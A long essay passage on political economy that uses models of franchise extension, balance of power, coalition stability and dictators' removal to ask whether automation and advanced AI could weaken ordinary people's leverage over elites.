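Rulers have always needed people to grow food. Yet states have existed for about five thousand years, and for nearly all that time most were dictatorships of some kind. Democracy has become common only in the last two centuries. If needing workers were enough to produce democracy, it should have appeared much earlier and more often.

The calculation suggests why it did not. A landlord might have lost almost everything without his peasants, but they lived scattered across the countryside and had trouble organising, so they were probably easy to repress. He also had a lot to lose by giving them power, because land is easy to divide and peasants with votes might well have divided up his.

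Owners of industry may have had less to fear from democracy than landlords did. A car factory is harder to share out than an estate, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Employers also gain educated workers when voters demand schools. Industry may also have made democracy more dangerous to refuse, because workers crowded into cities where they could gather near the centres of power, armies relied on mass conscription, and a stoppage in one industry could halt many others.

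Some people who accept this explanation expect widespread automation to turn the elite's incentives against democracy. Strikes and refusals to serve would lose their force. Conceding democracy would also cost the elite more, because most people would live on state benefits and have good reason to vote for larger ones. Redistribution might do little damage to production if the machines ran equally well for new owners.

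This is a plausible account of why democracy came late, but such theories are hard to confirm. Two centuries is also a short period to base predictions on. Some social trends that had lasted that long later died out, while others continued for thousands of years.

### Why an elite might grant the vote

Even a strong bargaining position does not explain why people would get votes instead of money, which is what Ford's workers got. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) proposed an answer based on the fear of revolution.

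*Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9* (Acemoglu, 2024) sets out a simple version of the theory. A rich elite governs, and the poor can revolt. A revolution always succeeds, but it permanently destroys part of the economy's productive capacity, and the poor receive everything that is left. Suppose total income is 100, of which the elite gets 60 and the poor get 40. If a revolution would destroy half of the economy, the poor would gain by revolting, because they would get the remaining 50. If the elite's share were only 45, the poor would already have 55 and would lose by revolting.

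Write *e* for the elite's share of income and *d* for the share that revolution destroys. The poor have 1 − *e* before a revolution and 1 − *d* after it, so revolution pays when

1 − *d* > 1 − *e*, that is, *e* > *d*.

In the first case *e* is 60% and *d* is 50%, so the elite faces a real threat. It would lose everything in a revolution, so it would much rather hand over 10 a year and keep 50. But the poor may not believe the elite will keep paying, because they can threaten revolution only at certain times, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war, and the elite can stop paying once the danger has passed.

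Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later posted a correction to their paper, but simple arithmetic can illustrate the argument. Suppose taxes can transfer at most 15 a year, because the rich would move their wealth out of reach of any higher tax. If revolution is possible in one year out of ten, and the elite pays only in that year, the poor receive 55 once and 40 nine times. That averages 41.5, well below the 50 they could get by revolting now. If the poor have the vote, they can set the tax themselves and receive 55 every year. The elite then keeps 45, which is less than it would like but more than the nothing it would keep after a revolution, so it grants the vote because the poor would not accept a promise of future transfers.

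Now suppose revolution is possible in nine years out of ten. The poor can expect 55 in those years and 40 in the tenth, an average of 53.5. That is more than they would get from revolution, so they can accept payments and the elite can keep its monopoly on power. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that a well-organised working class may be less likely to get the vote, because the elite has to keep its promises to people who can punish it at almost any time. They think this may help explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had a strong socialist party, introduced a welfare state without conceding real power to voters.

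This part of the theory applies wherever people have leverage now and expect to lose it later, in strikes as well as revolutions. The plebeians in Livy's story had learned this from Servilius by the time they left Rome, so they had good reason to want magistrates of their own instead of another promise.

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take the vote back once it has granted it. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes difficult after they have formed political parties. The vote is a better guarantee than a promise only while excluding them remains difficult. If it is difficult because people can strike or revolt, automation could weaken the guarantee long after the elite gave it.

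### A threat to revolt rather than to stop work

The model only partly supports the argument that the powerful are restrained by needing workers, because nobody in it goes on strike. The elite gets its income from property and fears that the poor will seize that property. It would have the same fear if machines did all the work.

Automating work could make revolution more attractive to the poor. Suppose it raised the elite's share of income from 60% to 90%. Acemoglu and Robinson note that skills are harder to seize than other wealth, and an automated economy would rely less on skills, so suppose also that a revolution would destroy only 20% of the economy. Out of a total income of 100, the poor would then have 10 under the elite and 80 after a revolution. On these assumptions, the elite would have more reason to share power after automation than before.

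This result depends on the assumption that revolutions always succeed. Real ones often fail, and their success depends heavily on whether soldiers and police obey the elite. Human soldiers can refuse to fire. If machines could do their job, the poor might have no chance of winning a revolution, however much they stood to gain from it. So the model supports the idea that elites depend on people's obedience more than the idea that they depend on people's work.

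The threats of strikes and revolts can peak at different times. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* argues that revolt is most likely when the poor have little to lose by it, for example during a recession. But employers usually need fewer workers in a recession, so the threat of a strike tends to be weakest when revolt is most tempting. A reform made during a boom would therefore fit workers' leverage better as an explanation, while one made during a slump would better fit fear of revolution.

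Von Knebel doubts that fear of overthrow was the main reason for the rise of democracy. He notes that how heavily armed a country's citizens are has little correlation worldwide with whether it is a democracy. This is fairly weak evidence, because an unarmed crowd can still be hard to suppress. Von Knebel gives more weight to rulers' need for mass armies, for taxes to pay for wars, and for educated workers. If he is right, ordinary people's usefulness did more to win them the vote than Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves think that rivalry within the elite probably contributed too, with one faction enfranchising new voters to gain their support.

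### The difficulty of acting together

An elite that would lose 80 if all its workers withdrew loses almost nothing if one of them does, as was the case for Ford in 1914. Olson's argument against expecting mass rebellion also applies to strikes, because each worker would share in the gains from a successful strike even without joining it, but would lose wages by joining a failed one. The 80 may therefore considerably overstate the workers' leverage.

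Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson wrongly infer what a group will do from what would benefit the group. If he is right, people can be extremely poor and have much to gain from revolution, yet never attempt one.

Acemoglu and Robinson's partial answer is that revolutionaries can keep the rewards for people who take part, which removes the temptation to stay at home and let others take the risk. During the Vietnamese revolution, the Communists gave land to peasants who cooperated, even though they preferred collective farms in principle. In the model this is enough to make the threat work, because the poor threaten to seize property, and those in power give them the vote to prevent it. A strike for the vote is harder to organise this way, because if it succeeds, the workers who kept working get the vote too.

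Rewards do not fully solve the problem, because people may still hold back if they expect everyone else to. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge this in a footnote and set it aside. But their argument does not require people to be organised all the time. If the poor unite only once in a generation, they have more reason to demand something lasting. Difficulty in organising could then help to explain why they get a vote instead of payments, but only if they sometimes unite.

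A different reply is that the need for workers can restrain the powerful even when the workers are not organised. Olson's settled bandit leaves farmers part of the harvest because each of them could otherwise decide, alone, to grow less. An engineer can likewise leave for a better employer on her own. Kulveit and colleagues have this kind of pressure in mind when they write about implicit control, so Apolte's objection weakens their argument much less than it weakens a theory of revolution. However, this pressure protects workers only as far as the work requires. An owner who needs healthy and skilled workers has a reason to feed and train them, but he may have no reason to let them vote.

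## Whether rivals stay rivals

Other elites may restrain an owner who feeds and trains his workers but denies them the vote, though only while they stay independent of him and of each other. One might conquer the rest, or they might merge or agree to stop competing. Olson's account of democracy begins with a stalemate between leaders. Without a constitution to protect it, such a stalemate could last for centuries or end within a year.

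### How much extra effort wins

The economist Jack Hirshleifer asked when rivals can coexist without a higher authority. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Each participant divides its effort between using what it holds and fighting to keep it or take more. This can produce a stable pattern, as when two tribes each farm their own valley and guard the pass between them. Hirshleifer called this a spontaneous order rather than chaos, though he considered the order fragile.

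Its survival depends mostly on what a side gains by fighting harder. In the model, relative success equals relative effort raised to a power *m*:

share of A / share of B = (effort of A / effort of B)ᵐ.

If A puts in twice as much effort as B, it ends up with about 59% of the resources when *m* is 0.5, 67% when *m* is 1, and 89% when *m* is 3. Hirshleifer called *m* the decisiveness parameter, because a high value means a small advantage settles the contest.

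A's larger share also gives it more to fight with next time. The table shows what follows if A starts with twice B's effort and each side always spends the same fraction of its resources on fighting.

| Value of *m* | A's share after one contest | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 54% | 52% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 89% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

When *m* is below 1, the weaker side recovers and the two become more equal again, but when it exceeds 1, each victory makes the next one easier and coexistence fails. In Hirshleifer's full model the sides also choose how much to spend on fighting, which the table leaves out.

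Walls and mountains probably lower *m*, since doubling the number of besiegers may achieve little against a well-stocked fortress. A weapon that can destroy an opponent's forces in one blow would raise *m*. Rivals who have coexisted for generations at a low *m* may have no warning of what a new weapon will do to them, because their coexistence is evidence only about the old conditions.

To coexist, each side must also have enough left to live on. Suppose two equal rivals each have 100 and need 60 to feed their people. If an arms race takes 30 from each, they survive on 70. If it takes 50, both fall short, even though neither has taken anything from the other. Anarchy can therefore break down into hierarchy, with a winner on top, or into what Hirshleifer called "amorphy", a state with neither kind of order.

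The formula is open to question. In an earlier note on such contests, Hirshleifer pointed out that success might depend on the difference between two efforts instead of their ratio. Armies of 200,000 and 100,000 have the same ratio as armies of 20,000 and 10,000, but the difference between them is ten times as large. Growth that multiplies both sides' forces by the same factor would therefore preserve the balance if the ratio matters, but could end it if the difference does.

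### Allies who would be next

Weaker rivals can also combine, but they then have to worry about what their allies will do after winning. Acemoglu and the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied coalitions in countries without democratic institutions, where nothing forces members to keep their promises. In their model, a group with more than half of the total strength can eliminate everyone outside it. The winners may then turn on one another in the same way.

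Among three leaders with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, any two together outweigh the third and could remove him, but the stronger partner could then remove the weaker. If 3 and 4 removed 5, for example, 4 could then remove 3. The weaker partner in every possible pair therefore refuses, and no pair forms. None of the three can win alone either, so all of them survive without having to trust each other.

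Suppose a fourth leader joins them with a strength of 10, about 45% of the total. He wants an ally, but he could afterwards eliminate any one or two leaders who helped him, since even the leaders with 4 and 5 have only 9 together. The other three have 12 between them and already know that no pair among them will form. They can therefore live safely with one another once the strongest leader is gone, so they remove him.

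With a strength of 13 he would have outweighed the other three and could have eliminated them. The most dangerous position in this model is therefore a lead big enough to frighten the others but too small to defeat them. It gives the leader good reason to grow quickly and the others good reason to strike before he has grown.

The same reasoning implies that having more rivals is not always safer. If four leaders are nearly equal in strength, any three can remove the fourth and would be safe from one another afterwards, so the group shrinks to three. Seven nearly equal leaders are stable again. It takes at least four of them to overpower the rest, but a winning group of four, five or six would then shrink to three, and any leader who expected to be removed later would refuse to join. Eight are unstable, because seven of them could safely remove the eighth.

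Stable groups are also vulnerable to accidents. Suppose three members have power 3, 4 and 5. If the weakest died of a fever, the strongest would outweigh the remaining member and could take everything. If the strongest found a silver mine and his power grew to 8, he would outweigh the other two together.

The model assumes that everyone knows everyone's strength, looks several moves ahead and can eliminate others without losses. Real wars involve losses, which might allow all four rivals to survive. Mistakes can have the opposite effect. If 4 wrongly believed himself stronger than 5, he might help to remove 3 and discover the error too late. The model gives a good reason why selfish actors could maintain a plurality without any rules, but they would need a lot of foresight.

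### Leads that widen

The strengths in that example stay fixed unless something unusual happens. Buterin worries that economies of scale normally make strengths more unequal. A large firm can spread the cost of a laboratory or a factory over more sales than a small one, and a large state can do the same with a navy. If one actor is twice as big as another this year, it may be slightly more than twice as big next year. Such a runaway lead grows because being ahead makes further progress faster. If nothing slowed this process, one actor would eventually outgrow all the others combined.

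He identifies two factors that have historically slowed this process. The first is diseconomies of scale in large organisations, where departments quarrel, information gets lost on its way to the top, and distant branches act independently. The second is diffusion, the spread of a technology, or of control over it, from leaders to others. This happens when employees change jobs, competitors take products apart to see how they work, or governments spy.

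Faster growth also leaves less time for events to interrupt a lead. A lead of 2 to 1 that widens by 1% a year takes about 160 years to reach 10 to 1. In that time the leading firm may lose its best managers, and the leading state may fight a ruinous civil war. If each year brought a decade's growth, the lead would reach 10 to 1 in about 16 years, within one leader's career.

Diffusion can stop a lead from growing without eliminating it. Suppose the leader pulls ahead by a fraction *g* each year, while the follower closes a fraction *d* of the gap between them by copying. The lead then settles at

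1 + *g*/*d*.

With *g* at 1% and *d* at 2%, a lead of 2 to 1 shrinks to 1.5 to 1 and stays there. If a decade's growth happens in one year, *g* rises to about 10.5%. The lead then settles at about 6.2 to 1 if copying doesn't speed up, but close to 1.5 to 1 if copying speeds up as much as growth does. So faster progress threatens a plurality of powers mainly when growth speeds up more than copying, and whether that happens may depend on how well the leader can keep secrets.

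Firms can also shorten the process by buying one another. Standard Oil took over most of its competitors in American oil refining in the 1870s, and a court ordered its break-up in 1911. No court has that kind of power over rival states.

Firms that remain separate may still stop competing. Suppose the firms in a market can share a profit of 100 a year by keeping prices high. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole 100 for a year, after which prices collapse and no firm makes a profit. If there are two firms, the cheat gives up 50 a year and is worse off in total from the third year on. If there are ten, it gives up only 10 a year and stays ahead for almost a decade. Collusion is therefore easier to sustain among fewer firms, and every merger that removes a competitor makes it easier for those that remain.

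### How often balancing failed

States have the longest record of rivalry without a higher authority. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reported eight case studies covering more than two thousand years, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, and ancient India and China. Its findings contradicted any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. Many scholars of international relations have held that rivalry tends to preserve itself, because states will balance against any state that threatens to dominate the rest. But they drew almost all of their evidence from modern Europe and the twentieth century.

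In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check a state that might dominate the whole system. A state could do this by making an alliance or by strengthening itself, for instance by copying the leading state's army. Joining the leading state against a hated neighbour did not count. They examined what states tried to do as well as what happened, because the outcome was repeatedly hegemony, and outcomes alone would have refuted balance-of-power theory. They defined hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy.

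Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons why rivals failed to stop a rising power. Distant states had an incentive to leave the fighting to those on the frontier, and frontier states that expected to lose might submit to avoid annihilation. Rulers also had trouble knowing which state to fear. When several states had ambitions, an alliance against the old hegemon could help a new one take its place, and a ruler might reasonably prefer a strong but distant power to a slightly weaker one next door.

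In the model, the leader with a strength of 3 is saved by knowing exactly how strong everyone is and always seeing what comes next. These rulers had neither advantage. The model also assumes that each state is a single decision-maker, whereas these states had officials whom an aspiring hegemon could bribe and factions it could play against each other. The Greek historian Thucydides repeatedly describes cities falling to treachery. A ruler who wanted to strengthen his state through reform often had to overcome powerful subjects who would lose by it.

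Conquest could also make further conquest easier. As rulers learned to govern larger territories and send messages across them faster, they could draw soldiers and taxes from a conquered province for the next war. The same feedback makes a high *m* so destructive in Hirshleifer's model. Power in farming societies came largely from land, which an army could take. Scholars disagree about whether conquest still benefits the conqueror in the same way, because a modern economy may be harder to exploit by force.

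Balances of power that lasted often had outside help. In modern Europe, Russia and the United States entered from the edges of the system and opposed states that were growing too strong at its centre. Local loyalties also made conquered peoples more likely to rebel. Geography had no consistent effect across the cases. The Aegean Sea obstructed Persia's expansion into Greece, but the Romans used the Mediterranean as a highway for their empire.

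Rivals can also stop restraining a leader without disappearing. Korea and Vietnam survived as separate states alongside Ming China but accepted a subordinate place. A count of independent governments would have missed that one clearly stood above the others.

Eight systems, some of which overlap in place or time, are too few to give a failure rate for modern rivals. A state can also meet the definition of hegemony without concentrating power irreversibly. Rome, the usual example of an empire that dominated its world, still had to deal with the Parthians to the east and German tribes to the north, and it eventually fell. All eight systems predate nuclear weapons, which allow a state to inflict terrible losses on a much stronger enemy. So although the cases are good evidence that rivalry does not reliably preserve itself, we can infer little from them about how long any particular group of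 rival powers will last.

The theory still has some defenders. Duck of Minerva's blog post *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* allows for a weak version, in which states feel some pressure to balance but other forces can overcome it. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, argued that the world's reaction to Donald Trump's threats should surprise nobody. Walt has long held that states unite against the state that threatens them most, which need not be the strongest. If he is right, countries may readily unite against a threatening neighbour while a stronger but less threatening power continues to grow.

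### How dictators lose power

Inside a dictatorship, the rivals are ministers, generals and party officials. They live close to the ruler and usually command some force of their own, so they may be better placed to resist him than a distant state is to resist an empire. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik examined all 316 dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could clearly establish how 303 of them fell.

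| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising removed him | 32 | 11% |
| He stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| An assassin killed him | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power intervened | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any forced removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers carried it out. Coups still predominate if one excludes dictators who lasted less than a year, who may have been unusually weak. They outnumber uprisings and resignations under public pressure combined by more than three to one. These findings clearly favour rivalry over popular pressure as an explanation of how dictators fall.

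Svolik's data are weaker evidence about why rulers fell. Generals may remove a president because they want his job, or because street protests have convinced them that they will fall with him if he stays. Svolik would record a coup in both cases. A popular uprising can also depend on what the army does. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu fell to one in 1989, but only after the army refused to go on using force against the protesters. The check by dependence was a major reason he fell, because he needed the soldiers' obedience and lost it, and nobody inside the palace had to defeat him.

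The count also misses threats that worked without being carried out. A dictator who died of natural causes may have headed off an uprising by raising wages, or a coup by sharing power with his generals.

Some dictators do escape their rivals. Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten to replace them, from established autocrats, whose allies no longer pose a credible threat. Stalin began as the first among equals and gained limitless power over every Soviet official. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for about half a century and then retired. When such rulers lose power, it is usually not because their allies removed them. A foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

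Allies who could stop a dictator may let him grow stronger because each step is small. Imagine that an ally has 20 units of power and the dictator takes 2. A rebellion has an 80% chance of restoring the 20 and a 20% chance of leaving the ally with nothing, so it is worth 16 on average, and the ally does better to accept 18. The dictator is now a little stronger, and the next rebellion may have only a 75% chance of restoring the 20. When he takes another 2, the ally compares a sure 16 with an average of 15 and gives way again. If the dictator had demanded 6 at the start, the ally would have rebelled, because a sure 14 is worse than an average of 16.

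The ally would have resisted the first demand if the outcome of a rebellion had been certain. Svolik thinks even a little uncertainty can let a dictator accumulate power this way, but that established autocrats should be rare because a dictator has to succeed several times to become one. Secrecy helps the dictator because his allies may not notice what he has taken until much later. Committees and ruling councils with regular meetings and formal rules make a power grab easier to see, but they cannot enforce anything by themselves because no independent authority in a dictatorship can compel the ruler to obey.

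Svolik's main example of a system that used such bodies well was China from the time of Jiang Zemin, who became party leader in 1989. The example looks weaker now than when he wrote, because in 2018, under Xi Jinping, China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency. The party's leading bodies remained, but one of the clearest signs that a leader was overstaying was gone.

Even a successful coup may leave power as concentrated as before. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) compiled data on every breakdown of an autocratic regime between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people, and their data include transitions from one autocracy to another as well as transitions to democracy. A change of leader can alter even less than a change of regime. Nikita Khrushchev still had rivals who could replace him, and Leonid Brezhnev did so in 1964, but Soviet citizens had no more say in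 choosing Brezhnev than in choosing Khrushchev.

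## Whether rivalry at the top protects the people below

Rivals at the top, like those in the Soviet leadership, can keep restraining one another without helping anyone else. Whether outsiders gain depends largely on what the rivals are competing for.

### What rivals would pay

Suppose two rulers both want settlers, each of whom would add 10 a year to a ruler's income. If there were only one ruler, he might give a settler 3, just enough to live on, because the settler would have nowhere else to go. With two, the second can offer 4 and still gain 6, so the first offers 5, and the bidding continues until it approaches 10. Neither ruler will offer 11, because he would lose money on every settler who accepted.

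Rivalry raises the settlers' income from 3 to 10 in this example, but no ruler will bid more than an extra settler adds. If machines did the work so well that an extra settler added only 2, the bids would stop at 2 however many rulers competed, and a settler needs more than that to live on. If an extra settler added nothing, no ruler would bid at all.

Rivalry can also make people more useful. A ruler who fears invasion might value each settler at 15 instead of 10 because the settler can fight as well as farm. If machines later did the fighting, that value would fall back to 10 even though the threat of invasion remained.

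For rivalry to protect the settlers, they also have to be free to accept the better offer. Serfs and slaves did not have that freedom, and their masters were often very good at restraining one another.

### Masters who checked one another

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, formed by the union of the two countries in 1569, elected its kings, and great nobles dominated its parliament. Each of these nobles had an absolute veto, which served to maintain an equilibrium among them, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Poland-Lithuania Overwhelmed*. The veto deadlocked parliament and took away much of the monarchy's remaining power, leaving its kings among the most constrained in Europe.

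The nobles' peasants were serfs, who owed their lord labour and could not leave without his permission. Culture.pl's *What is Serfdom?* describes how, from the sixteenth century, more productive farming in the West gradually made Polish grain uncompetitive. The nobles could protect their income only by producing more, so they worked their serfs harder, colonised more land, or both. Competition in the grain market therefore made the serfs' lives worse.

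The nobles valued the veto and the law as protections for themselves. Wilanów Palace's *Political Ideals of Gentry* quotes an expert's view that the average nobleman did not mind ineffective law "as long as it preserved his privileges".

This case also fits poorly with the argument from dependence, because the nobles needed their serfs but evidently found it easier to force them to work than to bargain with them. Some serfs ran away and joined the Cossacks, armed bands in the borderlands of Ukraine and southern Russia. The Cossacks revolted in 1648 and offered Ukraine to the Russian tsar six years later, so a rival power did give them a way to abandon their king. Russia offered much less to an ordinary peasant, since it had serfs too.

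The United States combined Madison's separation of powers with slavery until 1865. Its Constitution counted each enslaved person as three-fifths of a person when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, which gave the slaveholding states extra seats for people who could not vote. The Constitution also required states to return anyone who escaped from slavery in another state, which in the bidding example would be an agreement among the rivals not to bid.

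Rivalry between North and South helped to end slavery, but it was not enough by itself. Ending slavery took a civil war, which began more than seventy years after the Constitution took effect, and by then the North also needed soldiers. Nearly 180,000 Black men served in its army.

### Why existing voters might want more voters

Britain is a more hopeful case. Its elite had long competed for office in Parliament, and it extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without being overthrown. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argued that many existing voters stood to gain from these extensions, because a larger electorate would change what politicians offered them.

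Suppose a country has 100 citizens who each have 1 unit of money, and only 50 of them can vote. The government can spend all 100 units on sewers worth 3 units to each citizen. One party promises the sewers. The other promises slightly more than 3 units in cash to 33 of the voters and nothing to anyone else. The second party wins by 33 votes to 17, nobody gets sewers, and the other 17 voters lose the 1 unit they had.

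If all 100 citizens could vote, the same money would still buy only 33 votes, so the party promising sewers would win and everyone would get 3. The 33 favoured voters would be barely worse off, and the other 17 would be much better off. A voter who did not know which group he would be in should therefore support the wider franchise, even if the people who gained the vote could not threaten him.

In Lizzeri and Persico's fuller model, voters who receive favours may oppose reform. Reform passes when public goods become valuable enough that the voters who receive no favours form a majority. If the government can offer only cash, every existing voter opposes reform, because new voters would take a share of it.

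British cities had begun to need public goods badly. Cholera killed about 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and life expectancy in large provincial cities in the 1830s was only 29. Epidemics that began in the poor districts of London spread to the rich ones. But many towns had no governing corporation, and some corporations rented land cheaply to their own members or spent their funds on feasts.

Between 1790 and 1890, local government's share of all public spending rose from 17% to 41%, and much of the increase paid for sewers, filtered water and paved roads. Poor relief peaked at 2% of GDP in 1820 and was below 1% for most of the period after that. While the vote for Parliament was expanding, reforms in 1818–19 and 1834 made the running of poor relief less democratic by giving wealthier property owners up to six votes each. These reforms are hard to reconcile with the view that the elite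 extended the franchise mainly to transfer money to the poor.

Politicians of the time gave similar reasons. In 1822 Lord John Russell, who campaigned for reform for decades, told the House of Commons that 19 out of 20 members for boroughs with fewer than 500 people had supported projects he considered wasteful. Among members for boroughs with more than 5,000 people, 47 out of 113 had supported them. Russell chose the projects himself, so his count is better evidence of what reformers believed than of how much money the old system lost.

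The spending figures can be read in other ways too. Fast-growing cities would probably have built more sewers no matter who could vote. Parliament also legalised strikes after the 1867 reform, which may have raised wages without appearing in the public accounts. Direct taxes rose after 1870. Lizzeri and Persico accept that popular pressure played a part and offer their theory as a complement to Acemoglu and Robinson's account of reform under threat of revolution.

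If Lizzeri and Persico are right, competition at the top helped the poor where their interests matched those of existing voters. The poor got clean water because cholera could spread to those voters, who gained little from poor relief and let some of it be cut. A wealthy Londoner benefited from sewers in the East End whether or not anyone there worked for him, so automation alone would not remove this reason to help. But the rich might stop paying for sewers if they could protect themselves from disease in some other way.

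*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* groups this theory with others in which elites extend the vote to get larger contributions to public projects they cannot finance alone. In these theories, elites share the vote partly because they need the new voters' money. An elite that could pay for everything with what its machines produce would not have this reason to share the vote.

### Parties looking for allies

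Elites can also extend the vote because they disagree with each other. *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise* (Llavador and Oxoby, 2004) divides the elite into landowners, who oppose paying taxes to promote industry, and capitalists, who support it. Industrial workers want to spend even more on industry than the capitalists do, because this spending raises their wages. In many of the historical cases, farm workers followed their landlords or their church.

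Suppose there are 8 landowners, 10 capitalists, 60 industrial workers and 100 farm workers. If only the elite votes, the landowners pull policy away from what most capitalists want. The capitalists' party can fix this by enfranchising 8 industrial workers, whose votes offset the landowners' and give the median capitalist the deciding vote. Enfranchising all 60 would put the workers in charge, so the party stops at 8. The landowners' party might prefer to enfranchise everyone, because landowners and farm workers together would have 108 votes against 70.

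This helps to explain why conservatives sometimes supported a wider franchise than liberals did. Otto von Bismarck introduced votes for all men in the North German Confederation in 1867 and in the German Empire in 1871, expecting loyal country people to outvote the liberals. He did not let parliament control the government, and when the new elections began to benefit socialists, he brought in laws against them. French conservatives, by contrast, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850. In Denmark, a liberal prime minister, J. C. Christensen, blocked further electoral change once he suspected that his party would not gain from it.

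Llavador and Oxoby find support for their theory in eleven countries, though case histories leave much room for interpretation. The evidence fits less well with the link they draw between the franchise and economic growth. They list Germany after 1867 among the countries that did little to promote industry, yet it became one of the world's leading industrial powers. Their evidence about party motives does not depend on that classification.

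On this account, outsiders get the vote when a powerful faction expects them to support it, and they can lose it for the same reason. Although the workers in the theory never strike or threaten to, the liberals can recruit them only because the workers' wages depend on industry, which gives the two groups a common interest. If the factories ran without workers, the owners might struggle to find allies among people who no longer earned anything from industry.

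### Newly rich outsiders

Some outsiders are rich, such as merchants and manufacturers in a country run by landowners, who may have no say over taxes or the courts. Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratisation* that such groups push for democracy to protect themselves from the state, and that elites' fear of the poor matters less than most theorists suppose.

Suppose the landowners have an income of 60 and the manufacturers have 20, and the landowners' government takes 30% of the manufacturers' income, or 6. If each side's chance of winning a rebellion matches its share of their combined income, the manufacturers have a 25% chance. Rebelling would save them 1.5 on average, so they will not do it if it costs 5. If industry then grows until the manufacturers also have 60, the government takes 18 from them and their chance of winning rises to 50%. Rebelling would now save them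 9 on average, which is more than the cost of 5, so they can credibly threaten it. The landowners would also expect to keep only 9 of the 18 by fighting. If fighting would cost them more than 9, they do better to share power.

Ansell and Samuels conclude that unequal landholding makes democracy less likely, because it strengthens the old elite, while unequal incomes make it more likely, because they often reflect the growth of a new middle class. They report that two sets of data on inequality support both predictions. They also compare Britain in 1867 with China in 1880, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all incomes are equal to 1 when one person has all the income. Britain, the country that democratised, had a coefficient of 0.51, while China's was 0.24. The comparison illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because the two countries differed in many other ways.

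The theory is less informative about people who are not rich. Ansell and Samuels describe the masses as "politically inert" in their basic model, although they extend it to full democracy later. Ordinary people benefit from the manufacturers' victory partly because Ansell and Samuels assume that the new rulers tax everyone, including themselves, at the same rate and spend the money on something everyone can use. Real manufacturers might secure only their own property. Since their power comes from wealth, they could do so even if machines did all their work.

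### Bidding for votes

Competition for votes could still benefit people who add nothing to production, though the bidding example seems to leave them with nothing. Their votes do not depend on their work. Suppose machines produce 1,000 and whoever wins an election among 100 idle citizens decides how to spend it. Two parties that badly want office could bid up to 10 per citizen, as much as the two rulers would pay for a productive settler. If the machines came to produce 10,000, the parties could bid up to 100 per citizen.

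All of this assumes that the winner takes office and the loser leaves. Lizzeri and Persico likewise assume that parties keep their promises and that votes decide who governs. Somebody has to enforce the election result, and people who no longer work cannot do so by going on strike.

Strong rivals at the top might protect the people below. Suppose office is worth 100, and the losing party could fight for it with a 50% chance of success, losing 30 either way. Fighting is then worth 20 on average. Waiting for the next election, with an equal chance of winning, is worth 50, minus something for the delay. The losers will probably wait, whether or not anybody needs the voters' labour. They may fight if they expect the winners to cancel the next election, or if they see no chance of ever winning one.

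The same two parties could take turns in power just as peacefully with 50 voters as with 100. Their rivalry better explains why they respect the vote count than why everyone gets to vote. A party that relies on poor voters has a good reason to defend their right to vote, but it also has to be strong enough to do so. In France in 1850, the opponents of the new voting restrictions were too weak to stop them.

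### Balance abroad and repression at home

Foreign rivals have even less reason to protect a country's citizens. Amodei warns that several powers might each have advanced AI and be unable to defeat one another, yet each could still repress its own population. The citizens would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with. He compares this situation with the rival autocracies in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

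If three governments each had a strength of 30, they might deter one another, but a population with a strength of 3 would still face its own government's strength of 30. The other two governments' combined strength of 60 would help that population only if they chose to use it on the population's behalf.

This is a forecast, since nobody has yet used the technology in this way, but foreign rivals have restrained governments abroad without restraining them at home before. The Soviet Union faced powerful rivals for decades without allowing its citizens competitive elections. Rivals do sometimes help one another's domestic opponents, and Amodei himself wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from inside. But a foreign government can withdraw that help as soon as it gets what it wants.

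Rivalry also gives governments a reason to build tools that threaten their own citizens. Amodei thinks democracies need AI for defence, but he worries that officials could turn it against the public because so few people would have to cooperate. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. A government that feared falling behind a foreign rival might find such limits hard to keep.

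### When competition pushes people out

The same competition that makes employers bid for useful workers can make them replace workers who cost more than machines. Suppose two firms sell a product for 100. One employs people and spends 90 on each unit, while the other uses AI and spends 60. If the second firm cuts its price to 80, the first loses 10 on every unit it sells at that price. Its owner may care about the workers, but he has to replace them or eventually close. An owner without competitors could keep charging 100 and keep his staff, if he were willing to earn 10 per unit instead of 40.

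Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to make firms hand over decisions about investments and suppliers to AI. The process may begin before the AI is ready. People are less likely to train for jobs they expect to disappear, and employers are less likely to train them, so human workers become less skilled while the AI improves.

Some of this pressure comes from law. Employers who hire people must pay social contributions and follow rules on wages and safety, but they face few equivalent costs when they use AI. If such rules accounted for 20 of the difference of 30 between the two firms' costs, a government could remove most of that difference by taxing AI in a similar way. It could also require every firm to keep people in certain roles, so that no firm lost customers by complying.

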